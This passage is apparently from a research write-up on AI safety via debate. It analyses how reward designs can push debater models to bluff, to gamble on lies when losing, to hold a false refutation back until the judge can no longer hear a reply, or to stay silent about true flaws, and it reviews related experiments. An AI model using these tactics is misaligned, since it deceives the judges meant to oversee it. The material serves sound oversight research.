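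For each problem, the researchers sampled 50 proposals, 50 critiques of each proposal and 20 rebuttals to each critique. The resulting tree contains about 50,000 complete debates and cost roughly $500 per problem. They evaluated it from the end backwards. For each critique, they favoured the rebuttals that scored best for the proposer. Then, for each proposal, they favoured the critiques that hurt it most after those rebuttals. Finally, they favoured the proposals that did best against those critiques.

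In the two-turn example, greedy selection compares 0.80 for the bluff with 0.65 for the sound argument and keeps the bluff. If the critic's pool contains the refutation, selection through the tree compares 0.20 with 0.60 and keeps the sound argument. Otherwise, it makes the same mistake as greedy selection.

The researchers could also vary how strongly each side selected. Rank the items in a pool of size N from 1 (worst) to N (best). If a player draws n items at random, with replacement, and keeps the best, the probability that it ends up with the item of rank r is

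(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

The first term is the probability that no draw ranks above r, and the second is the probability that every draw ranks below it. In a pool of 50, the top item has a 2% chance of being picked with one draw and an 18% chance with ten. Best-of-10 therefore clearly favours a player's strongest moves but falls well short of perfect play.

The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the debater and a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B, as the judge. The 28 problems included programming problems from LiveCodeBench, grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, and theorems from miniF2F to prove in the formal language Lean. The researchers picked problems that Sonnet solved in at most 60% of attempts, to leave room for improvement. They measured how often the selected proposal was correct.

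| | Programming | Grid puzzles | Lean proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a critic, compared with the judge alone | More accurate | More accurate | More accurate |
| Then adding a rebuttal | More accurate | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Selecting the strongest critiques | No detectable difference | No detectable difference | No detectable difference |

On the programming problems, selecting proposals against the judge alone raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy, as one would expect if the judge's first reaction were the whole reward. Adding a critic removed this effect, and the win rate fell while accuracy rose. On the grid puzzles, selecting against the judge alone improved accuracy by about 20 percentage points, so a judge's first reaction can be a good guide on some tasks.

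Debate also gives the judge more text and uses more computing, which alone might explain the gains. To check this, the researchers let the proposer think for longer, up to the length of the longest debate. Debate still did better on programming and grid puzzles, but the extra thinking helped more on the Lean proofs. Results on 30 randomly chosen problems, not filtered for difficulty, followed the same general pattern.

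#### Why a stronger critic made no difference

Selecting the strongest critiques had no measurable effect, which is surprising because the argument for debate depends on an opponent that looks hard for flaws. Arcadia Alignment leaves open whether stronger critics help. Heavier selection relies on fewer critiques from the pool, so the estimates get noisier where a benefit ought to appear. The problems may also have been so easy that even an ordinary critic would not fail.

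The overall result also hides differences between problems. Stronger critics did help on five of the ten programming problems, usually because they found a specific input on which the program failed. On another problem, no critic could find such an input, and selecting the strongest critiques made the proposer less accurate.

One published critique shows that the link between persuading the judge and being right can be weak. A proposer had guessed a formula for the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point of a branching network. One critique tried several small cases, found no error, and left the judge at 0.59 in the proposer's favour. A stronger critique said that for a centre joined to two outer points, the correct answer was 4 but the formula gave 6, and the judge's score dropped to zero.

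The correct answer is 5. The first step reaches one outer point, the second returns to the centre, and reaching the other outer point from there takes three more steps on average. The formula was wrong, so the judge's verdict was right, but it was based on a false calculation. A critic rewarded for the drop in the judge's credence would have received the full reward for that calculation.

A follow-up analysis of Arcadia Alignment's data found that extra critiques help mainly when the researchers average the judge's scores across them, which reduces noise. Picking the most damaging critique added little, except on programming problems with rebuttals.

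The critic's basic competence seems to matter. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that on code and logic problems, a critic helps only if it can tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge can alone. Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening position, and rebuttals neither improved nor worsened the verdict. This is compatible with the gains from rebuttals in the tree experiment because the two studies measured different things. A judge can make as many mistakes as before and still rank proposals well enough for better ones to win.

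#### What selection leaves out

*Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* (2026) points out that selecting among samples reveals only behaviour that the original model already produces reasonably often, whereas reinforcement learning can gradually reach behaviour that the model almost never showed at first. A rare but highly persuasive bluff might never appear among 50 proposals yet come to dominate after long training.

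To keep costs down, the critics in the tree experiment also had no private space to reason. They often raised several supposed flaws and withdrew them before finding a real one, and by then the judge had grown suspicious. A critic that could reason privately before responding would probably do better.

Neither Khan and colleagues nor Arcadia Alignment compared greedy and full-tree selection on the same debates. The tree experiment comes close for the opening turn, because its judge-only version ranks proposals before anyone attacks them, but that version is a separate game with no critic. Nobody put the proposals chosen by greedy selection into the full debate and counted how many lost to a refutation that full-tree selection would have taken into account. The same comparison for critics would show whether a critic that ignores the coming rebuttal makes weaker attacks.

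### Risky lies by a debater who is behind

Rewarding only the final verdict removes the incentive to win a turn at the expense of the debate, but it gives a losing debater a reason to take risks. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where a player who is behind starts a large, uncertain fight because losing by fifty points is no worse than losing by one. A debater can gamble on a lie in the same way.

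Suppose A is behind. Honest argument would leave the judge's credence at 0.30, and A would certainly lose. A lie would leave it at 0.70 if B misses the flaw, which happens one time in four, and at 0.05 if B exposes it. When only winning counts, the lie gives A a 25% chance and honesty gives it none. When the reward is the final credence, A receives 0.30 for honesty and an average of only 0.21 for the lie, so it stays honest.

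Irving and colleagues suggest a graded score for this reason. The judge would give A any number from −1 to 1, and B would get its negative. The game stays zero-sum, but a debater no longer gains from a gamble that makes the average outcome worse. However, judges must give more information than a choice of winner. The graded score also works only against a fairly competent opponent. In this example, the lie gives A the better average score if B misses the flaw more than about 38% of the time.

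This makes the choice between rewards harder. Rewarding the net change in credence discourages this kind of lie in a farsighted debater, but replacing the last credence with the verdict restores the incentive to tell it.

A debater rewarded for the verdict is tempted to bluff in fewer situations than a myopic debater. It has reason to gamble when it expects to lose and to avoid risk when it is comfortably ahead. A myopic debater bluffs whenever the bluff moves the judge further, whatever the state of the debate. Irving and colleagues also point out that some risk-taking is useful, since a losing debater may search for a subtle argument that turns out to be important and true.

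The complexity-theory argument for debate does not capture this problem. It assumes perfect players and a judge that always reacts to a given transcript the same way, so no move has an uncertain outcome.

A debater rewarded only for the verdict may still want to know what the judge thinks during the debate. In Daniel Filan's interview *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (2022), Irving describes a debater who believes she has made good points but asks for the judge's current view so that she can change her approach if the judge has misunderstood. The judge's opinion is useful to her even if nobody rewards her for it. Filan objects that knowing the judge better might help a debater manipulate them. Irving replies that he would not feel safe relying on a malicious debater's ignorance of its judge, and that safety should come from a game in which honesty is the best strategy. However,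 under a win-or-lose verdict, a debater that learns early that it is behind can use that information to decide when a risky lie is worth trying.

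## Holding back a refutation until the last word

A debater that looks ahead can also gain by saving a good argument for later. Suppose A has made a claim that B knows how to refute. B can refute it on its next turn, or say something harmless on that turn and refute the claim on its last turn.

B can benefit from holding back a refutation for two separate reasons. A may have no turn left to answer it. And if the trainer rewards each debater for the gains it makes on its own turn, B gets more reward by waiting until A has raised the judge's credence in A's position, because the refutation can then lower that credence further.

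### Refuting at turn 2 or at turn 4

The judge starts at p = 0.50, and A's opening claim raises p to 0.70. If B refutes the claim at turn 2, p falls to 0.20, A's reply raises it to 0.30, and B has nothing to add at turn 4. If B uses turn 2 for filler instead, p falls only to 0.65, A builds on the unchallenged claim and raises p to 0.85, and B's refutation at turn 4 lowers it to 0.20.

| | Refute at turn 2 | Wait until turn 4 |
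|---|---|---|
| Judge's credence in A after each turn | 0.70, 0.20, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.70, 0.65, 0.85, 0.20 |
| B's own-turn gains | 0.50 + 0 = 0.50 | 0.05 + 0.65 = 0.70 |
| B's level payments | 0.80 + 0.70 = 1.50 | 0.35 + 0.80 = 1.15 |
| B's net changes over the debate | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| B's net changes if A has a fifth turn | 0.20 | 0.20 |

When each debater is rewarded for the gains on its own turns, B earns 0.20 more by waiting. Half of this comes from A being unable to reply, which leaves p at 0.20 instead of 0.30. The other half comes from A's third turn, which gains 0.20 instead of 0.10 and so leaves B more to win back.

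If A gets a fifth turn, the debate ends at p = 0.30 whether B refutes early, leaving A with nothing more to say, or waits, in which case A's reply lifts p from 0.20 to 0.30. A debater rewarded for the final verdict therefore has no reason to wait. But B's own-turn gains are still 0.50 if it refutes early and 0.70 if it waits. A's own-turn gains are also higher when B waits, at 0.50 rather than 0.30, so A has no reason to press B for its objections.

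This extra reward depends on A using the time. If A adds nothing at turn 3 and p stays at 0.65, B gains 0.05 and then 0.45, which is 0.50 again. (Releasing information in small pieces to collect more pay is a related tactic.)

A myopic B refutes at once, because refuting gains 0.50 this turn and waiting gains only 0.05. For a debater with discount factor γ, waiting is worth 0.05 + 0.65γ², since the 0.65 gain comes two turns later, at turn 4. That exceeds 0.50 only when γ is above about 0.83, so B delays only if it gives enough weight to later rewards. Bluffing under net change rewards instead requires short-sightedness. In the earlier two-turn example, A bluffed only when γ was below 0.27. Under own-turn gains, a very patient debater has reason both to bluff and to delay refutations.

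Level rewards favour the early refutation, by 1.50 to 1.15, because B is rewarded again at turn 4 for what it gained at turn 2. But they still reward refuted bluffs. Net change rewards favour waiting only if B has the last word and γ is above about 0.91. If A gets a fifth turn, the two plans are equally good for a debater that doesn't discount, and any discounting favours refuting early.

### When the last word misleads the judge

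B's refutation was sound in that example, so leaving it unanswered does the judge little harm. Saving a refutation for the last word is more dangerous when the refutation is false. Suppose A's claim is true and B's false refutation lowers p from 0.70 to 0.20, but A can bring p back to 0.65 by exposing the error. In a four-turn debate, B loses if it gives the refutation at turn 2 but wins if it waits until turn 4, when A can no longer reply.

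Both a final-verdict reward and a net-change reward encourage B to wait here, so choosing between them cannot fix the problem. Trainers have to change the rules of the debate or limit what the last speaker can say.

The last word does no harm if the final speaker can present only true facts. In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) describe a listener who wants to know which of two sides has the majority of five facts in its favour. Debater 1 must name three facts, and debater 2 wins if and only if it can show that one of the three is on its own side. This procedure never produces a wrong verdict, even though debater 2 speaks last, because a debater in their model cannot falsely claim that a fact supports it. Khan and colleagues' use of verified quotations placed a weaker form of this constraint on language models, which could still misrepresent what a genuine quotation meant.

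### Speaking at the same time

If each side writes its speech for a round without seeing the other's, neither side alone speaks last. Both sides can still save an argument for the final round, where it will go unanswered.

Debaters respond to each other less when they write simultaneously. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, settled on a compromise after pilot debates at New York University. Their debaters wrote opening statements simultaneously, so that the first speaker could not frame the whole dispute and a dishonest debater could not fit its story to the honest debater's. They then took turns, which kept them on a single line of argument and made the debate easier for the judge to follow.

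Simultaneous speeches also make own-turn gains hard to define. The judge updates its credence once, after reading both speeches, so the trainer can't tell which speech moved it. The trainer could show the judge one speech at a time, but then each debater's reward would depend on which speech came first.

#### What a reply can reveal

Glazer and Rubinstein studied how the order of arguments affects the listener's accuracy. They again used five facts, each favouring one of two sides, which gives 32 combinations. The debaters know all five facts, but the listener hears only two arguments in total. For each way of arranging those arguments, Glazer and Rubinstein looked for the rule for judging the debate that produces the fewest mistakes.

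- When the debaters speak in turn, one argument each, the best rule gets 3 combinations wrong.
- When one debater presents both arguments, the best rule gets 4 wrong.
- When the debaters speak simultaneously, one argument each, the best rule gets the equivalent of 5 wrong (some verdicts come down to chance).

Speaking in turn works better because a reply can convey more information than the fact it states. Under the best rule, each opening argument has its own list of acceptable replies. For instance, if debater 1 opens with fact 1, debater 2 can win only by replying with fact 2. If debater 2 offers fact 4 instead, the listener concludes that fact 2 must support debater 1's side.

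People seem to reason somewhat like this. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 people to imagine arguing that one television channel was better than another. The opponent had cited an expert's report on Tuesday's programmes, and they could answer with an equally favourable report on Wednesday's or Thursday's. About 69% thought Wednesday's report was the better reply, although it was no more relevant than Thursday's.

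The advantage of speaking in turn depends on the listener using a fairly complex rule. Glazer and Rubinstein also tried a simpler rule for a dispute about five cities, in which debaters had to answer an Asian city with another Asian city and a non-Asian city with another non-Asian city. It gave the wrong result for 7 combinations, while an equally simple rule for a single speaker was wrong for only 4. A debater with only one argument cannot delay it. Glazer and Rubinstein also did not intend their model as a general theory of debate.

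Still, in this model the judge might discourage delay by treating B's silence about A's claim as a sign that B has no answer. That alone is not enough under own-turn gains. Suppose p rises from 0.70 to 0.80 after B's filler, A raises it to 0.90, and B then refutes the claim and brings p to 0.20. B loses 0.10 and gains 0.70, so it still earns 0.60, compared with 0.50 for refuting at once. The judge would also have to give the late refutation less weight. If it brought p down only to 0.40, B would earn 0.40 and do better by refuting early.

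#### An experiment with both orders

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) ran debates in both formats for *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. Four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) argued about 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion. Each side had three turns of about 200 words, and Claude 3.5 Haiku was the judge. In the sequential format, each of the six pairs of models held 290 debates and took turns opening. The second speaker won significantly more than half of the debates in every pairing except o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash.

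Some of that advantage may come from how openers chose their sides rather than from the last word. Before each sequential debate, the opener read a description of the judge, which the researchers had written to clash with the opener's own views, and then chose which side to argue. Openers often switched sides to suit the description, but the judge never received it and had instructions to be objective. Carro and colleagues also found that models were less persuasive when they argued against their own views, so many openers may have put themselves at a disadvantage.

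The order of the text may also help the second speaker, because the judge might favour whatever it read most recently. In the simultaneous format, the researchers had the judge read the speeches in both orders and averaged the results. They couldn't do this in the sequential format, where each speech answers the one before.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that going second helped in this set-up, but weak evidence about how much of the benefit came from the opponent being unable to reply. Giving the first speaker a short final reply would help separate the causes. The questions also had no agreed right answers, so the experiment cannot show whether the advantage made verdicts less accurate.

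### An ending that nobody can predict

A debater cannot plan for the last turn if it doesn't know which turn will be last. Suppose the debate continues after each turn with probability c. From turn 2, B reaches turn 4 only if the debate continues twice, so under own-turn gains waiting earns B 0.05 + 0.65c² on average, the same formula as before with c in place of γ. B therefore refutes at once if the chance of stopping after each turn is more than about 17%.

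The debate must have no fixed maximum length, or B can gain by delaying a false refutation. In the earlier example, A can expose B's false refutation, and the reward depends on the final verdict. Suppose the debate stops after each turn with probability 17%, but always stops after turn 4. If B makes the false refutation at turn 2, it wins only if the debate stops immediately, which happens 17% of the time. If B waits for turn 4, the debate reaches that turn 69% of the time, and B wins whenever it does. Without the fixed maximum, a false refutation has the same 17% chance of going unanswered whenever B makes it, so B gains nothing by waiting.

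Random endings waste many debates by stopping them early. With a 17% chance of stopping after each turn, only about 57% of debates reach turn 4. In 17% of debates, the stop comes right after A's opening, leaving the judge at 0.70 before B has spoken.

Random endings also make bluffing safer, since the debate may end before the opponent can respond. In the game from *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, for instance, some bluffers would escape the 2-point penalty for being refuted if the debate ended early. A random ending affects a debater in much the same way as impatience, so a trainer who uses one to prevent delayed refutations loses some protection against bluffs.

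### A guaranteed reply

Another remedy is to let A answer anything new that B says, as the fifth turn in the earlier example does. This removes the 0.10 that B gained from the last word, but B's own-turn gains are still 0.20 higher if it waits. A trainer who uses own-turn gains therefore has to change the reward as well.

But A's reply may contain something new, which B should then be able to answer, and so on. The rules can limit each reply to the point in dispute, or the debate can continue until neither side has anything to add. Hafer and Landa (2015), in *Optimal Institutions for Majoritarian Debate*, analyse a version of the second approach for debates that end in a majority vote. In their model, speakers reveal everything without delay if they are allowed to restart the debate before every vote. A speaker who saves an argument for the end then gains little, because the other side can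 reopen the debate. In training, however, every restart takes more computation and more of the judge's time, and debaters who can keep inventing plausible objections might never stop.

### A ban on new arguments at the end

Competitive debating has long dealt with this problem, usually by restricting the closing speeches. At the World Universities Debating Championships (WUDC), eight speakers take turns. According to the WUDC *Debating and Judging Manual* (2023), the last speaker has to summarise the debate and "must not add new arguments". The second-to-last speaker, whom the last speaker can still answer, "should not" add any.

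The National Parliamentary Debate League's *Round Rules* are more detailed. Judges should disregard new arguments in the two closing speeches, including new responses to old arguments, but debaters may still rephrase or further analyse what they have already said. The one exception is that the government side, which speaks last, may answer points that the opposition first raised in its final main speech, because it had no earlier chance to do so. If a debater thinks a closing argument is new, they can stop the clock and take 15 seconds to explain why, and the other side gets 15 seconds to respond.

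Under this rule, B would have to refute A's claim at turn 2, because A made it at turn 1. If A had made the claim at turn 3, B could still refute it at turn 4. In a longer debate, B could wait until the last turn on which the rules allow new arguments. A could then answer, but B would still collect the higher own-turn gains.

A judge can find it hard to tell a new argument from a better version of an old one. In *New Arguments in Rebuttals*, Lisa Schumacher gives this kind of difficulty as a reason why another league, NCFCA, has no formal ban on new arguments. She explains that the league could not enforce a ban fairly or quickly, so it trains judges to disregard new lines of argument and leaves the decision to them. An AI trainer could have a separate model remove new arguments from the closing speech before the judge reads it. That model would make mistakes too, and debaters would learn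 to disguise new arguments as old ones.

The ban also has a drawback that matters more in AI safety than in a competition. If B honestly discovers a refutation late in the debate, the judge has to ignore it. That is fair in a contest of skill, but a judge who wants the right answer would be ignoring a true and relevant argument.

### A judge who decides when to stop

Michael and colleagues let the judge end the debate. Most of their debaters came from New York University's debate team. As in Khan and colleagues' experiment, they argued about hidden science-fiction stories and could use verified quotations. Each speech had a limit of 750 characters. After every round the judge could comment or ask questions, and then reported a credence, which the debaters could see. The judge then chose whether to stop or to pay for another round. If p* is the judge's final credence in the correct answer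 and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue, the judge's score was

log₂ p* − 0.05t.

A judge at 90% confidence would benefit from another round if that round were expected to raise its confidence by as little as two percentage points. The researchers didn't penalize the debaters for longer debates, because a debater who expected to lose might then have argued badly to finish sooner. Each debater's score was log₂ of the judge's final credence in that debater's answer, so temporary swings in credence didn't affect it. The two scores did not add up to a fixed total (they summed to −2 at a credence of 0.50 and about −3.5 at 0.90), but one debater's score could rise only if the other's fell.

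This arrangement makes waiting risky for B. If B says nothing useful while A raises p to 0.85, the judge may end the debate there. The judge can also ask B directly why it hasn't answered A's claim. Michael and colleagues recommend that debaters always argue as if the opponent may have another turn.

Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0. However, judges stopped too soon in about a third of the debates they got wrong. In 25% (only about six debates), they decided after a single round, before either side could answer the other's opening. In another 8% (about two debates), they stopped as soon as they had changed their minds. In all of these debates, nobody had a chance to challenge the judge's final reasoning.

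Michael and colleagues suggest requiring at least one more round after the opening and after any change in the judge's mind. The second requirement guarantees a reply only when the judge has switched sides, so it adds fewer rounds than guaranteeing one every time. In the earlier example, B's late refutation takes p from 0.85 to 0.20, so A would get to respond. If the judge kept switching sides, though, the debate would need a maximum length, and whoever spoke last would again have the advantage.

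Rewarding judges for accuracy also requires questions with known answers. A trainer could use such questions to teach a judge when to stop and then give it harder ones, but nobody could check directly whether it was still stopping at the right time.

### How much do later turns add?

A trainer could avoid most of these complications by giving the critic only one turn. Elasky and colleagues tested this by removing the rebuttals from their debates on code and logic problems. In the full version, the critic said whether it agreed with the proposer's solution and why, then both gave two rounds of simultaneous speeches. In the openings-only version, the judge saw only the solution and the critic's first response. For the three pairs of models where debate had helped most, the judge reached the same verdict with and without the rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases.

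*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) later added mathematics problems. The table shows the judge's macro-F1 scores, which measure accuracy from 0 to 1 and give equal weight to how well it identifies correct and incorrect solutions.

| Problems | Debater and judge | Full debate | Openings only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.906 | 0.896 |
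| Logic | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.773 | 0.761 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.690 | 0.709 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.746 | 0.727 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.575 | 0.625 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.833 | 0.846 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.791 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.739 | 0.752 |

The full debate scored higher in four rows and lower in the other four. The difference was below 0.02 in every row except the weakest pair on mathematics, where rebuttals seem to have made the judge worse.

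Different kinds of opening may explain the apparent conflict between this result and the mistakes that Michael and colleagues' judges made after a single round. Elasky and colleagues' critic had already read the solution, so its opening could contain a refutation. Michael and colleagues' debaters wrote their openings without seeing each other's, so a judge who stopped after that round had heard no refutation. Both results are compatible with the idea that one informed reply helps a judge a lot and further replies usually add little.

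Earlier experiments on the same collection of stories also used very short debates, with at most one refutation, and found no significant improvement in accuracy. Michael and colleagues suspect that debaters argue less reliably when they don't expect to defend what they say. Other differences may also explain the result, since judges in the earlier experiments could skim the story and couldn't question the debaters.

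Giving the critic a single turn prevents delay, but it also gives the critic the last word, which is dangerous if the judge trusts a mistaken critique. Elasky and colleagues found signs of such trust. With the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Critics tend to be wrong on harder questions, which probably explains part of the drop. But Elasky and colleagues think judges often just approved the critic's opinion, despite instructions to check it.

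The results also come from models that had not been trained on these debates. The critic could agree with the proposer and gained no reward by holding back its objection. If training taught critics to hold back their refutations, the openings would contain less and the later turns would matter much more. Elasky and colleagues limit their conclusion to judging answers and leave open whether rebuttals are useful in training.

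### Has anyone seen a debater wait on purpose?

None of these experiments reports a debater deliberately saving a refutation for a later turn, and none was designed to look for it. Most debate experiments would be unlikely to reveal it. In the three-turn debates of Kenton and colleagues and in Arcadia Alignment's tree experiment, the critic speaks only once, so it can't save a refutation for later. Khan and colleagues' debaters had three rounds, but greedy selection favoured whatever seemed most persuasive immediately.

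Michael and colleagues' human debaters had the foresight and enough turns to hold back a refutation until the end. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to present important evidence when it was needed, which the researchers attribute to limited skill. Some of their consultants did hide evidence. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. But this evidence went against the consultant's own answer, and the consultant hoped it would never come out, so hiding it is a different tactic from delaying a good argument.

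The evidence that people delay arguments is better outside these experiments. Schumacher says late arguments occasionally win rounds in her league, though she blames most of them on inexperience or poor organisation rather than a plan to ambush the other side. Critics of adversarial court systems complain of "trial by ambush", in which lawyers keep evidence secret before a trial so that their opponents are unprepared.

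A fairly simple test could look for the same behaviour in a trained AI debater. Researchers could give it a transcript that ends with a refutable claim, and tell it in half of the trials that this is its last turn and in the other half that it will speak again. A debater that refutes the claim whenever it can should do so about equally often in both cases. If it refutes the claim far more often when told that the turn is its last, it is able to refute the claim earlier but is withholding the refutation.

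## Charging debaters for being refuted

As a side effect, level payments and own-turn gains stop a debate from being zero-sum. In his 2020 essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, the alignment researcher Abram Demski proposed a per-turn rule that is non-zero-sum by design.

### The rule and the found $100

One debater opens with a proposal, and the two then take turns. The debate ends with some probability after each turn, or when neither has more to say. The judge assesses only what the speaker has just added, as if nobody will refute it.

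- If the new argument seems to refute the previous one decisively, the speaker gains 1 point and the opponent loses 2.
- If the speaker concedes or says something unconvincing, neither score changes.

In Demski's example, a person finds a $100 bill and asks what to do with it. Debater A suggests buying a kitten. Debater B objects that the person may have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and suggests doughnuts for the office instead. The judge finds this convincing, so B gains 1 point and A loses 2. A replies that a friend would take the kitten, and that the person's colleagues are too health-conscious to eat many doughnuts. A then gains 1 point and B loses 2, and B concedes.

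Both debaters finish on −1, even though A won the argument. If B had conceded at once, both would have finished on 0. Every successful refutation lowers their combined score by 1. Unlike under own-turn gains, both would be better off if the judge never changed sides.

The rule relies on a suggestion by Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, that whenever an option is terrible by a person's own values, there is some way to explain why to that person. A trainer can't just train an AI to produce such explanations, because it might learn to argue persuasively against anything. Demski therefore assumes that bad refutations can also be refuted, and so on at every level. One commenter noticed that this assumption is stronger than Armstrong's, because it requires both that a flaw can be described and that the judge can see that the description fits.

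Demski's judge is more fallible than the one in the 2018 complexity analogy, who has limited time but makes no mistakes within it. He imagines a person choosing a delivery route with an AI's help who approves any route the AI calls "peaceful" or "democratic", without checking the distance. Later turns are meant to correct errors like this, but they don't extend what the judge can compute, so Demski claims only that his version can handle problems in NP, not PSPACE.

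### When a lie beats a concession

Suppose A has no honest reply left but can invent a false one that the judge will accept. Conceding earns 0. The lie earns 1 point immediately. The debate then stops with probability s. If it continues, B refutes the lie with probability q, and A loses 2. On average the lie is worth

1 − 2q(1 − s),

so lying beats conceding when 2q(1 − s) is below 1. If A lost only 1 point, the lie would be worth 1 − q(1 − s), which is above zero unless B refutes every lie and the debate never stops early.

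| Chance of stopping after each turn | Penalty of 2 | Penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | A lies if B refutes fewer than 50% of lies | A lies unless B refutes every lie |
| 10% | A lies if B refutes fewer than 56% | A always lies |
| 25% | A lies if B refutes fewer than 67% | A always lies |
| More than 50% | A always lies | A always lies |

The chance to lie again later doesn't move these thresholds, because a second lie is worth telling only if the first one was.

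The formula assumes that A gives full weight to the points it may lose on B's turn. With a discount factor γ, the lie is worth 1 − 2γq(1 − s). If B refutes 90% of lies and the debate stops 10% of the time, A needs a γ above 0.62 before it prefers to concede. A fully myopic A lies however large the penalty is. Demski nevertheless recommends the rule for "more myopic" training, as he does market making, which rewards a debater for moving a predicted opinion, because the score for a statement depends only on how the judge reacts to it and to the next statement. To make training more myopic in this way, a trainer has to count both reactions as the reward for the first statement, so that the debater needs to look only one reply ahead.

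The penalty of 1 fails because only the last refutation affects the final scores, so debaters have the same incentives as under a final verdict. Net change payments fail for the same reason. Successful refutations alternate, with B refuting A's proposal, A refuting B's refutation, and so on, so the gains and losses cancel in pairs. If B makes the last refutation, B finishes on 1 and A on −1. If A makes it, or if nobody refutes anything, both finish on 0.

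With a penalty of 2, each debater receives that same result minus 1 point for every time the opponent refuted it. Demski's rule is therefore an ordinary zero-sum debate with a deduction for each refuted statement. Neither debater gains the deducted points, so the game is no longer zero-sum. In the kitten example, A makes the last refutation, so both would finish on 0 without the deductions. Each was refuted once, so each finishes on -1.

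### Letting a beaten debater give up

A final-verdict reward gives a losing debater a reason to risk a lie. Under Demski's rule, a lie that B would refute nine times in ten has an expected reward of 1 − 1.8 = −0.8 (ignoring early stops), while conceding earns 0, so A concedes.

This is why Demski wants scores to accumulate. A debater who keeps lying can keep losing points, and the points it has already lost don't affect what it should say next. He concludes that the game has an honest equilibrium if the debate is likely enough to continue. If each side expects the other to refute lies and to concede when it has nothing true to add, neither gains by lying.

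Many experiments rule out this kind of concession. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), for example, the instructions forbid debaters to concede or abandon their assigned statement and make winning the primary objective. Because the two statements oppose each other, one debater has to defend the wrong one.

Demski thinks that a game in which both sides can be honest would be easier to combine with other safety methods. For example, if developers had a tool that could detect deceptive reasoning inside a neural network, they could penalise that reasoning in both debaters. In ordinary debate, he argues, the second player is supposed to invent a plausible lie once the first has given the best answer, so the same penalty might stop training from making progress.

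But if the opening proposal is good, an honest B concedes immediately, which ends the debate. Few debates then reach the later turns, so the models get little practice at refuting dishonest objections. A trainer also can't treat a quick concession as a sign of honesty, because a debater may concede just to avoid the risk of being refuted.

### The fee can silence an honest critic

Vojtech Kovařík, whose analysis of debate Demski discusses at length, had concluded that payoffs must be zero-sum. He imagines a debater who notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5%, but would also have a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The debater points out the flaw if a confused judge declares a draw, but keeps quiet if confusion means that both debaters lose. Kovařík expects *any* departure from fully opposed payoffs to create a similar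 trade-off between exposing flaws and protecting the debaters' combined payoff.

The word "any" seems too strong. Kenton and colleagues share out the judge's votes between the debaters, but they also deduct some reward from a debater whose critique or rebuttal exceeds a word limit. Nobody receives the deduction, so the two rewards no longer add up to a fixed total. The critic still gains by exposing a flaw, unless the explanation exceeds the limit. The problem arises when exposing a flaw can lose the critic more reward than it gains, as it can under Demski's rule.

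Suppose A opens with a lie that B knows how to refute. Refuting it would gain B 1 point, but if the debate continues, A has probability r of persuading the judge with a false reply, and B would then lose 2 points. If s is the probability that the debate stops before A can reply, refuting the lie is worth 1 − 2r(1 − s) points to B on average. When s is 10%, B does better to concede whenever r is above 56%, and A then loses no points for the lie.

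The alignment researcher Rohin Shah raised this objection in the comments on *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. Demski replied, "You're right, that's really bad." He accepted that the chance of a successful dishonest reply has to stay below 50% in every case, which he called "a pretty high bar". The objection also undermines the earlier calculation, because the probability q that B refutes a lie depends not only on B's skill but also on whether B expects to be punished for speaking up.

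Changing the size of the penalty doesn't solve this. If the penalty is L points, both thresholds are 1/(L(1 − s)). With L = 4 and a 10% chance of stopping (s = 0.1), A stops gaining from lies once B refutes more than 28% of them, but B also stops making true refutations once A can answer more than 28% of them. A penalty works only if lies are refuted more often than the threshold and true refutations are answered less often. Demski roughly estimates that lying must be more than twice as hard as telling the truth. He notes that the comparison must be between the easiest lie and the hardest true refutation, since debaters can choose which lies to tell.

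Demski grants that Kovařík's concern applies whenever the debaters aren't already in the honest equilibrium. If a persuasive false refutation is always available, Demski's game resembles a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players do best if both hold back but each is tempted to exploit the other. A debater can gain 1 point by making its opponent lose 2. Unlike the players in that game, it can resign at any time, and resigning early is quite sensible when it doesn't know whether its opponent is honest.

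Another commenter repeated the standard worry that debaters without zero-sum payoffs may collude. Demski thought this treated the training process as too human. If training rewards only the near-term result of each statement, it should produce debaters who take an available point and ignore any tacit bargain. He made an exception for a model that had developed goals of its own, which he saw as a separate problem. This is a fair answer to the worry about bargains, but B doesn't need a bargain to keep quiet, because a debater who looks one reply ahead, as the rule requires, can already foresee losing 2 points.

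### Whether a final verdict would have been enough

Shah also doubted that the fee was needed. Demski assumes that every dishonest argument has a refutation, so an honest debater can always answer a lie. If the dishonest side runs out of persuasive replies before the debate ends, the honest side gets the last word and wins. Honesty is then the only equilibrium, and a single verdict at the end is enough to produce it.

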